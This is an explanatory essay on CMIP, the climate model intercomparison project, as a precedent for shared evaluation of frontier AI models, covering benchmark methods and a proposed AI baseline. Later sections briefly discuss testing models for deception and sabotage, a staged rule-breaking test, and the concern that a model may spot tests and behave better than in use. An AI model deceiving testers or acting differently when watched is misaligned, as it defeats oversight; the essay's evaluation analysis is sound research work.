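# Climate model intercomparison as a precedent for shared evaluation of competing AI models

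## What a model intercomparison project is

A model intercomparison project (MIP) is a study in which several groups run the same experiments on their own models and share the outputs for comparison. The best known is the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), which climate scientists set up in 1995 under the World Climate Research Programme. It is now in its seventh phase. Every few years, modeling centers (the institutions that build global climate models) run CMIP's experiments and put the results in a public archive in a common format. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research for governments, draws on that archive for its reports.

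The companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models ("developers" from here on) have no such arrangement. They compete, and outsiders want to know how their models compare, but each developer mostly tests its own models in its own way. CMIP looks like a precedent for a better approach, but how good a precedent it is depends on how it works and why climate scientists needed it.

### What a climate model computes

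A global climate model divides the atmosphere and ocean into a three-dimensional grid and uses the equations of motion and thermodynamics to calculate how the state of each cell changes over time. Its inputs, such as greenhouse gas concentrations or volcanic aerosol, are called forcings. The model produces decades or centuries of simulated weather, and the statistics of that weather are its climate. In a "coupled" model, the atmosphere, ocean, land and ice affect one another during the run. An Earth system model adds processes such as atmospheric chemistry and the carbon cycle, according to Eos, the magazine of the American Geophysical Union.

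The centers all start from the same physics but get different answers, partly because their models' grid cells are too large to represent most clouds individually. Cells in the first models measured tens of degrees across, and today's measure about a quarter of a degree, according to *An evolving Coupled Model Intercomparison Project phase 7 (CMIP7) and Fast Track* (Dunne, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025). A quarter of a degree is about 28 kilometers at the equator, and most clouds are much smaller. Modelers therefore write a parameterization, a formula that estimates the combined effect of all the clouds in a cell from the cell's average conditions. Physics limits the choice of formula but doesn't fully determine it, so two competent teams will write different ones. *Systematic benchmarking of climate models* (Hassler, Hoffman and colleagues, 2026) describes other choices on which centers differ,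 such as the vertical coordinates and whether ice sheets respond to the climate or stay fixed. The climate system is also chaotic, so the same model started twice from slightly different weather produces two different histories.

These differences can be large. In the 1980s researchers compared only the part of each model that computes how infrared radiation passes through a cloudless sky. *The Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP)*, by Durack, Taylor and colleagues, reports that they found discrepancies of 30 to 70 watts per square meter. By comparison, doubling the carbon dioxide in the air changes the planet's energy balance by roughly 4 watts per square meter. Later in the decade a project called FANGIO imposed the same change in sea surface temperature on 19 versions of atmospheric models. It traced most of their disagreement about warming to how their clouds responded, which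 a center with a single model could not have learned.

### From AMIP to CMIP7

Weather forecasters had been comparing their models since the 1970s. In 1989, the US Department of Energy set up a permanent program to do the same for climate models, the Program for Climate Model Diagnosis and Intercomparison (PCMDI), at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California. Its first major effort was the Atmospheric Model Intercomparison Project (AMIP), which the World Climate Research Programme endorsed in 1990.

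AMIP's short protocol had each group simulate the atmosphere of 1979 to 1988 with the observed sea surface temperatures and sea ice, a solar constant of 1365 watts per square meter and carbon dioxide at 345 parts per million. PCMDI supplied computer time, which gave many groups their first chance to run their model for longer than one annual cycle, according to Durack and colleagues. Twenty-six "diagnostic subprojects" then divided up the analysis. By 1995, 31 groups had taken part, almost the whole field, according to *The Coupled Model Intercomparison Project* (Touzé-Peiffer, Barberousse and Le Treut, 2020).

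An atmosphere over a prescribed ocean cannot tell anyone how much the ocean will warm. CMIP extended the idea to coupled models, and it grew. Durack and colleagues give these figures:

| Phase | Planning began | Experiments | Data | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMIP1 | 1989 | 1 | about 1 GB | a common protocol for atmospheric models |
| CMIP1 | 1995 | 1 | about 1 GB | coupled oceans, with a steady present-day climate |
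| CMIP2 and 2+ | 1997 | 2 | about 500 GB | carbon dioxide rising 1% a year |
| CMIP3 | 2003 | 12 | 39 TB | future emissions scenarios; data open to any researcher |
| CMIP5 | 2008 | 37 | 1.5 PB | carbon-cycle models and ten-year predictions |
| CMIP6 | 2013 | 322 | over 16 PB | a small required core and a menu of optional MIPs |

The organizers skipped the number four so that CMIP's phase numbers would match those of the IPCC's reports. CMIP and the IPCC are separate organizations, and the IPCC runs no models, but the matching numbers make the two easy to confuse. The design for CMIP7 came out in October 2025. CMIP (2025) describes it as a mandatory set of baseline experiments, the DECK, plus an optional set, the Assessment Fast Track, meant to be ready for the next IPCC report.

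### Six components, and one simulation that passed through them

Take away the climate content and six components remain:

1. Common experiments: every group simulates the same case under the same instructions.
2. Common input data: every group feeds its model the same forcings.
3. A common output format: every group uses the same variable names, units and file structure.
4. An open archive: anyone can download the files.
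5. Analysis by outsiders: people who did not build the models study the results.
6. Use in assessments: bodies that advise governments rely on those studies.

Zelinka, a climate scientist at Livermore, gave nearly the same list on a slide explaining how researchers had worked out fairly quickly why dozens of new models were more sensitive to carbon dioxide than their predecessors. The slide adds software for preparing and checking files and leaves out assessments.

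A single simulation illustrates the route. CM4 is a model from the Geophysical Fluid Dynamics Laboratory, a US government center in Princeton. For CMIP6, the laboratory used it to run the old AMIP experiment, which is still compulsory and simulates the atmosphere from 1979 on over a prescribed ocean. CMIP gives every center the same record of ocean temperatures. CM4 computes on a grid shaped like a cube inflated into a sphere, with 33 levels of its own, but the laboratory published the output on a latitude-longitude grid of about one degree and on standard pressure levels, so a program written for another center's files can read it too. The files went into the Earth System Grid Federation (ESGF), the network of data centers that serves CMIP output. Years later, *AIMIP Phase 1* (Henn, Bretherton and colleagues, 2026) used the CM4 output that was already public to compare a conventional model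 with eight new ones. The IPCC also drew on the CMIP6 simulations for its Sixth Assessment Report.

The eight new models in the project, AIMIP, were AI models, which learn how the atmosphere behaves from records of past weather; some also use conventional physics. Six groups submitted them, including Google Research, NVIDIA and the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). The organizers copied AMIP's experiment and CMIP's file conventions, and added rules about training. The learned part of a model could be trained only on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather, and only on the years 1979 to 2014, so the simulated decade from 2015 to 2024 tested the model on years outside its training data. The organizers also barred carbon dioxide as an input because its steady rise can indicate the date, which would let a model learn when each big El Niño happened instead of what effects an El Niño has.

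Henn and colleagues found that the AI models reproduced the historical climate about as well as CM4 did. But some of them underestimated the warming trend, and their predictions diverged when the organizers raised the sea surface temperature by 2 and 4 degrees. The German Climate Computing Center in Hamburg hosts the files, and PCMDI's *AIMIP (PROTOTYPE)* page already offers outside analysis of them. The project is too new to have appeared in an IPCC report. It shows that AI companies will join an intercomparison, at least with research models of the weather, but none of the eight models is a chatbot, a coding agent, or anything else people call frontier AI.

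### Neighboring arrangements

People who want better testing of AI cite several other precedents, which are easily confused with CMIP. They differ in who runs the test, who sees the outputs and whether anyone can fail.

| Arrangement | Who runs the test | Who sees the outputs | Pass or fail? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercomparison (CMIP) | each center, on its own model | anyone | neither |
| Leaderboard | the operator, or the entrants themselves | often only the scores are public | neither, but someone comes first |
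| Crash test (Euro NCAP) | an independent body | the public gets the ratings | a star rating |
| Financial audit | the company keeps the books, an outside auditor checks them | the auditor sees the books, the public sees the accounts and the auditor's opinion | in effect yes: an auditor can withhold a clean opinion |
| Blind prediction contest | organizers hold back the answers, entrants predict them | organizers first, usually the public later | neither, but the organizers score the entries |

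Climate scientists themselves insist on the contrast with a leaderboard. Hassler and colleagues write that benchmarking in CMIP is "not about ranking models or finding the 'best' model". A model that suits a study of the Asian monsoon may be a poor choice for Arctic sea ice, so users need consistent information about all the models. People do rank CMIP models, but they disagree about the criteria. *How to judge a model beauty contest?* illustrates this disagreement by comparing the task to college admissions. CMIP distributes the data and leaves the choice of criteria to its users.

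Euro NCAP, the European program that has crash-tested new cars since 1997, had to settle any disagreement about what makes a car safe before it could award star ratings. Carmakers at first complained that no car could earn the top rating, but Volvo earned it five months later.

CMIP also lacks the hidden answers that a blind contest needs. In the protein-folding contest CASP, for instance, organizers ask entrants to predict the shapes of proteins that laboratories have worked out but not yet published. Climate modelers running the AMIP experiment already know what the weather was in 1979, so the historical runs are not blind tests. Nobody can score the projections that matter most to governments, because nobody knows what the climate will be in 2100.

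### How developers test frontier AI

An evaluation is a test of an AI model's abilities or behavior under stated conditions. Many evaluations use a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. SWE-bench Verified, long a standard measure of programming skill, has 500 tasks taken from real software projects. A bare language model cannot open files or run code, so the tester connects it to a harness, the software, tools and settings through which the model takes the test. A model may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, so testers often average over several trials. Developers report the results in a system card, a document that accompanies a new model and describes how they tested it.

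Each of these choices can change the score, and developers choose differently. The forum post *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem*, whose author also wrote OpenAI's critique of SWE-bench Verified, tracks how companies have run that benchmark. Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489 of the 500 tasks, with a planning tool that it later dropped. It then ran all 500, averaging over 5 trials for Claude Opus 4.5, 25 for Opus 4.6 and 5 for Opus 4.7. OpenAI used 477 tasks and ran 4 trials for o3-mini. Google averaged Gemini 3 over 10 trials.

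Depending on the 23 missing tasks alone, a model that solves 80% of the 477 could score anywhere from 76% to 81% on all 500, and the scores of rival models are often closer together than that. Of the elements listed above, developers share the tasks and little else, so the experiment is only partly shared. Readers get averages, whereas a climate scientist would get the files. Climate modeling was similar before AMIP, when most groups analyzed their own models or left the analysis to close collaborators.

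Some testing happens before the public can use an AI model. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by a nonprofit evaluator, finds that developers' policies typically call for evaluations during training, before deployment and after it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes several kinds in its *Issue Brief* on the subject. A safeguard evaluation checks, for example, whether a model's protections stop it from helping someone create a new pathogen. An uplift study gives one group of people the AI model and another group only a web search, then compares how far each gets with a dangerous task. Outside organizations such as METR and Apollo Research run some of the safety tests. Pre-release results can affect whether and how a company releases a model, so these tests have a deadline and a consequence that a CMIP run does not have.

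### The argument from precedent

Nobody seems to have proposed a CMIP for frontier AI under that name. The best-known climate analogy is to the IPCC. Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues (2023), in *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)*, called for an expert panel to assess the evidence on what AI systems can do. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google, were among the signatories. Suleyman's *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC* counts "staying out of primary research" among the panel's merits. Such a panel would provide the sixth component without the five it depends on. The post on the evaluations ecosystem is closer to CMIP. It proposes that outside organizations run all the benchmarks that appear in model releases, and that in the meantime developers agree on shared methods and sign a joint report, but its precedents are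 Euro NCAP and financial auditing.

So the argument has to be put together from its parts. It runs like this:

1. Rivals can share a protocol without sharing their models.
2. Shared outputs yield knowledge that no center could get alone.
3. AI developers are like modeling centers in the respects that matter.
4. Therefore a similar arrangement would work for frontier AI.

Rival climate modelling groups have evaluated their models together for three decades. In *Climate Model Bake-Off*, Easterbrook (2014) conveys how unusual this is by imagining that Microsoft had 24 competitors, each with its own version of Word, and that all of them ran the same demanding tests and published every result. AIMIP is weaker support for shared evaluation among rivals than it looks, because its protocol also expects participants to release their models' weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, which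 would not reassure a frontier developer who wanted to keep them secret.

FANGIO's result about clouds is a clear example of shared outputs yielding new knowledge, but climate scientists dispute how long the returns last. Bjorn Stevens (2025), in a public comment on *The Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP)*, holds that researchers had already learned most of what there was to learn from CMIP3 and that CMIP5 mainly confirmed it. Ben Santer, reviewing the same manuscript, disagrees, at least for the study of what causes climate change, where having many models let researchers check that the human fingerprint did not depend on one center's assumptions. Touzé-Peiffer and colleagues argue that open data has produced many users who treat the models as black boxes, and whose findings are therefore of little help to the people trying to improve the models. Stevens accepts that the early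 phases advanced understanding, which suggests that researchers are likely to learn something from a first intercomparison but may not from a sixth.

The analogy depends most on the likeness between AI developers and climate modeling centers, which is also its least supported part. Easterbrook's picture of modeling centers is striking because software companies don't behave that way. Modeling centers routinely give their output away, while developers sell access to their models and have customers who read the scores. It's also unclear what the equivalent of the prescribed ocean would be, an input that is effectively the same for every model. Identical prompts and tools may not be enough, because developers train their models to work with particular harnesses, and a uniform harness could favor whichever model happened to fit it.

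The conclusion also uses the word "work" loosely. CMIP was built to help researchers understand why models differ, and models can't fail it. Someone who wants to know whether a new AI model is safe to release next week needs a verdict, and Euro NCAP is a closer precedent for that.

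## Common experiments and what makes two models comparable

CMIP gives every center the same experiments and inputs but does not try to even out the differences between their climate models. CMIP7 requires eight experiments, which together are called the DECK (Diagnosis, Evaluation and Characterization of Klima, the German word for climate).

### What each experiment isolates

Dunne and colleagues list the eight with their purposes:

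| Experiment | What the center simulates | What it isolates |
|---|---|---|
| piControl | the unchanging conditions of 1850, for centuries | the model's natural variability, and any drift |
| historical | 1850 to 2021, with every forcing varying as it did | how well the whole model reproduces the recorded past |
| amip | the atmosphere of 1979 to 2021 over the observed ocean | the atmosphere's errors, apart from the ocean's |
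| 1pctCO2 | carbon dioxide rising 1% a year | warming while carbon dioxide is still rising |
| abrupt-4xCO2 | an instant quadrupling of carbon dioxide | eventual warming, and the feedbacks behind it |
| piClim-control | the atmosphere over the model's own 1850 ocean surface | a zero point for the next two runs |
| piClim-anthro | the same, with the human influences of 2021 | the total human push on the energy balance |
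| piClim-4xCO2 | the same, with four times the carbon dioxide | the push from carbon dioxide alone |

Most of these runs are hard to interpret without a control run. A center runs the control, piControl, for about a century, then starts the historical run and the two coupled carbon dioxide runs from it. Subtracting the control from one of these runs leaves the effect of whatever the center changed. If the control is slowly warming because its deep ocean hasn't settled, researchers can see that drift and subtract it too.

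Two models that receive the same carbon dioxide don't trap the same amount of heat, because each calculates the passage of radiation in its own way. The three piClim runs make this difference measurable. They hold the ocean surface at its 1850 temperature, which keeps the model from warming much, so the change in its energy balance measures how strongly the inputs push its climate, known as the effective radiative forcing. Researchers can then tell whether a model warms more because it responds more strongly or because it received a stronger push. CMIP6 only encouraged these runs, but CMIP7 made them compulsory.

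### What CMIP fixes and what it leaves free

The inputs come from ten shared datasets, which cover greenhouse gases, emissions, fires, land use, volcanoes, ozone, nitrogen, sunlight, aerosol properties and, for the amip run, the observed ocean surface. The greenhouse gas dataset gives concentrations for 43 gases.

Keeping inputs equal takes care even in a control run, where they are held constant. Volcanoes erupt irregularly, and each big eruption cools the planet for a year or two. If a center left volcanoes out of its control run, the simulated ocean would settle into a slightly warmer state than the real one, and the historical run would begin with a spurious cooling once eruptions were included. CMIP therefore supplies a control file with volcanic aerosol fixed at its average for 1850 to 2021, and another with sunlight averaged over two solar cycles.

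The inputs still vary somewhat between models. In the historical run, a center may prescribe the concentration of carbon dioxide, or it may supply emissions and let the model's carbon cycle determine how much stays in the air. By 2014, concentrations in the emissions-driven CMIP6 models ranged from 15 parts per million too low to 20 too high. CMIP7 accepts either method, and a center whose model can do both runs the historical experiment both ways. In abrupt-4xCO2 and 1pctCO2, every center prescribes the concentration. CMIP also asks centers to document any departure from the standard forcings.

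Each modeling center decides everything inside its model, including the grid, the parameterizations and the tuning, which means adjusting uncertain parameters until the results match chosen targets. The center also decides how to run the spin-up, the long preliminary run that lets the ocean and land settle. The deep ocean can take thousands of simulated years to settle, and Dunne and colleagues don't require any particular spin-up method. They suggest only that any drift in surface temperature stay well below the historical warming rate of 1°C per century, and they encourage centers to describe their method.

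### Equilibrium climate sensitivity, worked through

Abrupt-4xCO2 shows what a common experiment can yield. A center quadruples the carbon dioxide and keeps the simulation going, preferably for 300 years. At first the planet absorbs more energy than it gives off. Call that imbalance N, in watts per square meter, and call the warming since the start ΔT. A warmer planet sheds more heat, so N shrinks as ΔT grows, and a plot of one against the other, year by year, gives points close to a straight line:

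N = F + λΔT

Here F is the imbalance at the moment of the quadrupling, before any warming. The slope λ is the feedback parameter, a negative number that gives the change in the imbalance for each degree of warming. Clouds, water vapor and melting ice all affect λ.

Suppose the best-fitting line has F = 7.4 W/m² and λ = −1.0 W/m² per kelvin (a kelvin is the same size as a degree Celsius). After 2 K of warming the imbalance is 5.4 W/m², and after 5 K it is 2.4. It reaches zero at 7.4 K, and there the warming stops. But that is the result of a quadrupling, which is two doublings, and each doubling adds roughly the same forcing. Equilibrium climate sensitivity (ECS), the eventual warming for a single doubling, is therefore half as much:

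ECS = −F/(2λ) = −7.4/(2 × −1.0) = 3.7 K

A second model with the same F and a λ of −0.8 has an ECS of 4.6 K, so a modest difference in feedbacks adds almost a degree. A third, with F = 8.9 and λ = −1.2, has the same ECS as the first, 3.7 K, despite its different forcing and feedbacks. The regression reveals this difference, which ECS alone would hide. piClim-4xCO2 provides a check because it measures F without relying on the fitted line.

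The method has two weaknesses. The plotted points don't fall on a perfectly straight line, and earlier phases of CMIP had only 150 years of simulation to fit the line to, so Dunne and colleagues now recommend 300. Halving the result of a quadrupling also only approximates the result of a doubling. Their optional Assessment Fast Track includes a run with an actual doubling because the two are very different in some cases.

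The abrupt-4xCO2 experiment quadruples carbon dioxide instantly, and it is useful partly because this is so unrealistic. In the historical run, greenhouse gases warm the planet while aerosol pollution cools it. A very sensitive model with strong aerosol cooling can therefore reproduce the past century about as well as a less sensitive model with weak cooling, even though the two would disagree badly about the next century. Abrupt-4xCO2 changes only carbon dioxide, and by so much that the response is far larger than the random variation in weather. But no observation can confirm the result, so the DECK also needs the historical and amip runs, which are worse at distinguishing models but can show that a model is wrong.

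### The same coding benchmark under different conditions

The nearest thing AI developers have had to a common experiment is SWE-bench Verified. Each of its 500 tasks comes from an issue that someone reported in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the report and the code, writes a change, and passes if the change gets through a set of tests that it doesn't see. OpenAI released the benchmark in 2024 with the researchers behind the original SWE-bench, after software developers had checked the tasks. Testers differed in their tools and prompts as well as in how many tasks and trials they ran:

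| Tester | Model | Tasks | Setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 489 | command line, file editor, planning tool |
| Anthropic | Claude 4 family | 500 | command line, file editor |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 | 477 | a short added prompt about checking solutions thoroughly |
| Google | Gemini 3 | apparently all 500 | command line, file operations, a tool for submitting |
| Epoch AI | many | 484 | command line, two kinds of file editor, reminders of the remaining budget |

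OpenAI left out 23 tasks because they did not run reliably on its computers. A model that solved 334 of the other 477, or 70.0%, could therefore score anywhere from 66.8% to 71.4% on the full set of 500. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API* lists the missing tasks and reports GPT‑4.1's score as 54.6%, or 52.1% if the 23 are counted as failures.

The missing tasks could have decided which of two rival models was ahead. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) gives GPT-5 a score of 74.9%, or about 357 of the 477 tasks it was scored on. McKay, in *Anthropic Drops Claude Opus 4.1, Beats OpenAI's o3*, reports 74.5% for Claude Opus 4.1, and Anthropic scored its Claude 4 models on the full 500. To stay ahead on the full set, GPT-5 would have needed to solve about 16 of the missing 23 tasks. It may well have done so, but the published scores don't show whether it would have.

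Missing tasks usually matter less than this range suggests. The research group Epoch AI leaves out 16 tasks that don't run reliably on its machines. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, dropping them would change GPT-5 mini's score on the benchmark's public leaderboard from 59.9% to 59.8%. Dropping them could shift a score by at most 3.2 points, and only if a model solved every other task and none of the 16.

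The test setup can change a model's score. When Epoch AI upgraded its harness, testing environments and token limits in February 2026, scores rose significantly for the same models on the same benchmark. Identical conditions don't remove the problem. The short prompt that OpenAI gave GPT-5 did not help o3, an older OpenAI model, so the gap between them would depend on whether a tester gave the prompt to both models or to neither. Climate scientists have the same problem with carbon dioxide, because equal concentrations produce different forcing in different models, and they added experiments to measure the difference.

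Even under identical conditions, models with the same average score can succeed at different tasks. Snorkel AI (2026), which runs a harder coding benchmark called Senior SWE-Bench, reported that Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol tied at 34.7%. Each solved 33 tasks, but only 13 tasks were solved by all three, and 55 were solved by at least one. Like the two climate models with an ECS of 3.7 K, they got the same number in different ways. An ECS regression breaks its number down into a forcing and a feedback, but a solve rate comes with no such breakdown, so researchers would have to work one out from the results for individual tasks.

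### Observations, answer keys and questions with neither

All climate models simulate the same Earth, which satellites, ships and weather stations have observed. Comparing the models with these observations can reveal errors shared across the field, which comparing the models only with one another would miss. For example, over recent decades the western tropical Pacific has warmed while the eastern Pacific has cooled slightly, but CMIP6 models on average produced the opposite pattern. Dunne and colleagues make this one of CMIP7's four main research questions.

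The most serious weakness in the analogy is that an AI model is itself the thing under study, not a simulation of something else, and nobody has an outside record of how dangerous or honest it is. How much this matters depends on what an evaluation measures.

Some evaluations do have a checkable answer. A proof checker accepts or rejects a mathematical proof, and a coding task comes with tests. But people write the tests, and they make mistakes. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and 59.4% had serious flaws, such as tests that required a function name or checked for features that the task never mentioned. These flawed tasks, about 82 in all, make up 16% of the benchmark, whereas Epoch AI had earlier estimated an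 error rate of 5 to 10%.

OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark and recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro. It later audited the successor too and withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken. Some of the broken tasks had tests that let incomplete fixes pass.

Scores kept rising on the flawed tasks all the same. By September 2026 the top result on Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page was 97%, from Claude Opus 5. On 500 tasks that leaves 15 failures, so the model must have passed at least 67 of the 82 tasks that OpenAI considered extremely difficult or impossible to pass as written. Better guesses about what the tests want may explain part of this. Another likely part is exposure during training, since OpenAI found that every frontier model it probed could reproduce details of some tasks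 or their solutions. A climate record has errors too, but a thermometer reading from 1950 doesn't become less informative because modelers have seen it many times. (They can still tune their models toward it, which is a separate problem.)

Other evaluations have a factual answer that testers cannot safely obtain. For example, to assess whether a model would help a novice make a pathogen, they can only measure how far people get with a harmless substitute. Testers can partly check a model's honesty by comparing its account of its work with the log of what it did. Checking whether the model is sincere about its reasons is much harder, because testers need an independent way to find out what those reasons were.

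Tendencies such as deceiving users or sabotaging a task are even harder to compare. Testers typically stage a situation, record what the model does, and have a second AI model judge the transcript against a written definition. Two teams with different definitions can get different rates from the same transcripts, and no measurement can show which team is right. A common protocol would make their rates comparable by requiring them to use the same definition, although the rates could all be wrong in the same way.

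AI testers have an advantage over climate scientists because they can experiment on the real object and repeat the experiment many times. Climate scientists have one Earth and can't rerun it. AI testers worry that a model may behave differently in use than in tests, and records of actual use could help them check this, as weather records help check climate models. OpenAI already builds some evaluations from user conversations with the identifying details removed. But each developer holds the records for its own models, while CMIP's observations are valuable partly because every center can check its model against the same ones.

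### Identical conditions or each developer's best

Testers disagree about whether to run every model in the same harness or let each developer choose its own. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* uses the same harness for every model and gives fair comparison as the reason. SWE-bench has two rankings. One is open to any system built around a model, and the other, Bash Only, is meant for comparing the language models themselves.

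The objection to a uniform setup is that customers don't use models that way. The programmer Simon Willison points out that giving every model the same system prompt makes the comparison fair but doesn't measure the quality of each developer's harness and prompts. Anthropic noted in the benchmark's early days that outside programmers had greatly improved results from the same model by optimizing the software around it. The objection is stronger for safety, because testers using a plain harness may miss something dangerous that the model could do with better tools.

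A developer's own harness isn't always the best one for its models. On CORE-Bench, which asks AI agents to reproduce published research, Claude Opus 4.1 did better with the benchmark's harness than with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, while Claude Opus 4.5 did much better with Claude Code. Comparing the two models in a single fixed harness would have given a misleading measure of the progress from one to the next.

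The dispute is partly about what counts as part of the model. CMIP can fix the forcings and leave the rest to the centers because everyone agrees that sunlight is an input and the cloud formula belongs to the model. A harness could be either, since someone studying the trained network would treat it as an input that should be the same for every model, while a company choosing a coding assistant would treat it as part of the product.

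An outside tester could therefore run each model both ways and publish both scores. Epoch AI already does some of this. Its standard harness includes file-editing tools in both Anthropic's and OpenAI's styles, so neither company's models have to use unfamiliar tools, and it also publishes results from Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. CMIP offers a precedent, since centers that can run the historical experiment from both carbon dioxide concentrations and emissions do both. The gap between a model's two scores would show how much its performance depends on the harness. Testers assessing what a model could do in the wrong hands should use the higher score.

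### A small baseline set for AI

The DECK is small, each run isolates something, and most of the experiments go back to CMIP5 or earlier, so researchers can compare a new model with one from 15 years ago. SWE-bench Verified lasted about two years before Vals AI retired it because the best models had nearly reached the maximum. Abrupt-4xCO2 can't wear out like that, because it has no maximum score. An AI baseline on the same principles might consist of five tests:

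1. A control. Every developer runs the same ordinary tasks many times in the same plain harness. The spread between runs shows how large a gap between two models has to be before it means anything.
2. A set of tasks with checkable answers, which each developer runs in the plain harness and again in its own. Outsiders audit the answers and replace the tasks as they wear out.
3. A ramp. The model attempts hard tasks with steadily larger budgets of time and computing, which gives a curve instead of a single score.
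4. A matched pair of runs on dangerous tasks, with the developer's safeguards on and then off. The difference isolates the safeguards, much as piClim-anthro and piClim-control isolate human influence.
5. A staged temptation. The model gets a task that it can finish only by breaking a rule, under increasing pressure, and then has to report what it did. Testers compare the report with the log.

The first three need little beyond agreement on the details. The fourth requires developers to run their models without safeguards and let someone see the results, which they may accept only under tight security. The fifth, like abrupt-4xCO2, uses an exaggerated change to bring out differences between models, and here the climate precedent is least reliable. A climate model responds to quadrupled carbon dioxide in the same way whether or not the scenario is believable, but an AI model may recognize an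 implausible scenario as a test and behave better than it otherwise would. A model that is better at spotting tests would then look more trustworthy than its rivals.

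## Standard output formats and the software that reads them

Two centers can run the same experiment and still produce files that no single program can read. One model may store air temperature as "T2M" in degrees Celsius, with rows running from south to north, and another as "temp" in kelvins, with rows running from north to south. CMIP prevents this with layers of rules, each specifying something the layer below leaves open.

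### From model output to a CMIP file

The bottom layer is netCDF, a file format that stores grids of numbers together with labels describing them. A program can read these labels to identify what a file contains, without a separate manual. But the format doesn't restrict the labels, so "T2M" and "temp" are both valid names for temperature.

The Climate and Forecast (CF) conventions define what the labels mean. The core of the conventions is a table of standard names, one for each physical quantity. A center can call its temperature variable anything internally, but the published file must give it the standard name "air_temperature" and a unit. Another label, the cell method, describes how the data were averaged. For example, "time: mean where sea" marks an average over time that counts only the sea. The CF community debates each new name individually, which takes a lot of work. *CMIP7 Data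 Request* (Mackallah, Juckes and colleagues, 2026) reports that CMIP6 led to 340 new names and CMIP7 to proposals for 103 more.

CMIP adds controlled vocabularies, which are lists of permitted terms for such things as models, institutions and experiments. A center registers its model's name once and has to spell it the same way in every file.

Most centers format their output with the Climate Model Output Rewriter (CMOR) or tools built on it. The center gives CMOR the data and a description of the data. CMOR looks up the variable in a table of requirements, converts the units, puts the dimensions in the right order, adds the labels and writes the file. If the description doesn't match the table, CMOR stops with an error. Some centers instead use XIOS, which writes files in the required format while the model is running.

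The file name repeats the most important labels. Here is one from CM4, the Princeton model, for CMIP6: tas_Amon_GFDL-CM4_historical_r1i1p1f1_gr1_185001-194912.nc.

| Field | Meaning |
|---|---|
| tas | air temperature near the surface |
| Amon | monthly data for the atmosphere |
| GFDL-CM4 | the model's registered name |
| historical | the experiment |
| r1i1p1f1 | first realization, initialization method, physics version and set of forcings |
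| gr1 | output on a regular grid instead of the model's own |
| 185001-194912 | January 1850 to December 1949 |
| nc | netCDF |

The fifth field is easy to overlook, but it helps show whether averaging two runs is safe. If a center repeats a run from slightly different starting weather, r1 becomes r2, and a researcher can safely average the two. If f1 becomes f2, the inputs have changed, and averaging may be a mistake. CMIP7 builds its names differently, so its variable list gives both the old and new forms.

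### Deciding what to save

A climate model calculates far more than anyone can store, so CMIP publishes a data request, which lists the variables that centers should save from each experiment. CMIP requested about 30 variables in its first two phases, 143 in CMIP3, 986 in CMIP5 and 2,063 in CMIP6. In a survey after CMIP6, CMIP found that users wanted still more variables while centers struggled with the size of the request.

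The CMIP7 request is about as long as the last one but easier to cut. It has 46 "opportunities", each linking a set of variables and experiments to a scientific purpose. A center that can't save everything can drop whole opportunities instead of guessing which variables somebody needs. Each group of variables also has a core, high, medium or low priority.

The core consists of 135 baseline variables. *Baseline Climate Variables for Earth System Modelling* (Juckes, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) bases the list on the most frequently used parts of the CMIP6 archive. An earlier version, still in CMIP's *opportunities record*, had 132. CMIP requests 97 of the variables from every experiment. The other 38 are daily or more frequent and take up much more space, so CMIP requests them only where someone has justified the extra storage.

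CMIP recruited five author teams through open calls, and they drew up most of the rest. The teams covered the atmosphere, the ocean and sea ice, land and land ice, the Earth system as a whole, and the impacts of climate change. Three rounds of public consultation followed between August 2024 and March 2025, and more than 1,500 people were invited. The centers' answers changed the request. To save space, CMIP6 had often requested a variable for only a few years of a run, but many centers found this so awkward that they saved either the whole run or nothing. Only five of the 46 opportunities now include requests for part of a run.

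A shared variable name helps only if it refers to the same quantity in every model. Albedo, the share of sunlight that a surface reflects, is often poorly defined in climate models. Researchers can also calculate it from the incoming and outgoing light. The teams decided to request albedo only in exceptional cases, such as sea ice, and to define each case explicitly.

### Analyses that run on every model

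Suppose researchers want to run 40 analyses on 50 models. If every model had its own format, they might need 2,000 pieces of conversion code, one for each combination. With a common format they need only 50, one for each model, which the centers write themselves. Analysts can then include new models, such as AIMIP's AI weather models, without extra work.

Three tools show what this makes possible:

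| Tool | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| ESMValTool | CMIP files, observations, and a "recipe" listing datasets, preparation steps and analysis scripts | plots, processed data and a log of the steps behind them |
| PCMDI Metrics Package | CMIP files and observations | tables of summary statistics, and charts comparing models |
| Rapid Evaluation Framework | newly published CMIP7 files and observations | diagnostics on a public website, also available to other programs |

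ESMValTool prepares data for comparison, for example by putting every model's output on the same grid. It also corrects known errors in particular datasets, because modeling centers don't follow the standard perfectly.

The Rapid Evaluation Framework is new in CMIP7 and builds on four existing tools, including the other two in the table. Hoffman, Hassler and colleagues write in *Rapid Evaluation Framework for the CMIP7 Assessment Fast Track* that centers' own evaluations often come out too late for assessment reports, are scattered across many papers and use different methods. The framework is meant to start automatically when a center publishes a simulation. It checks the labels, compares the output with observations and posts the results. It doesn't evaluate files that break CMIP's rules, which gives centers a practical reason to follow the rules. The observations are also in CMIP's format,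 so the framework can subtract them directly from a model's output.

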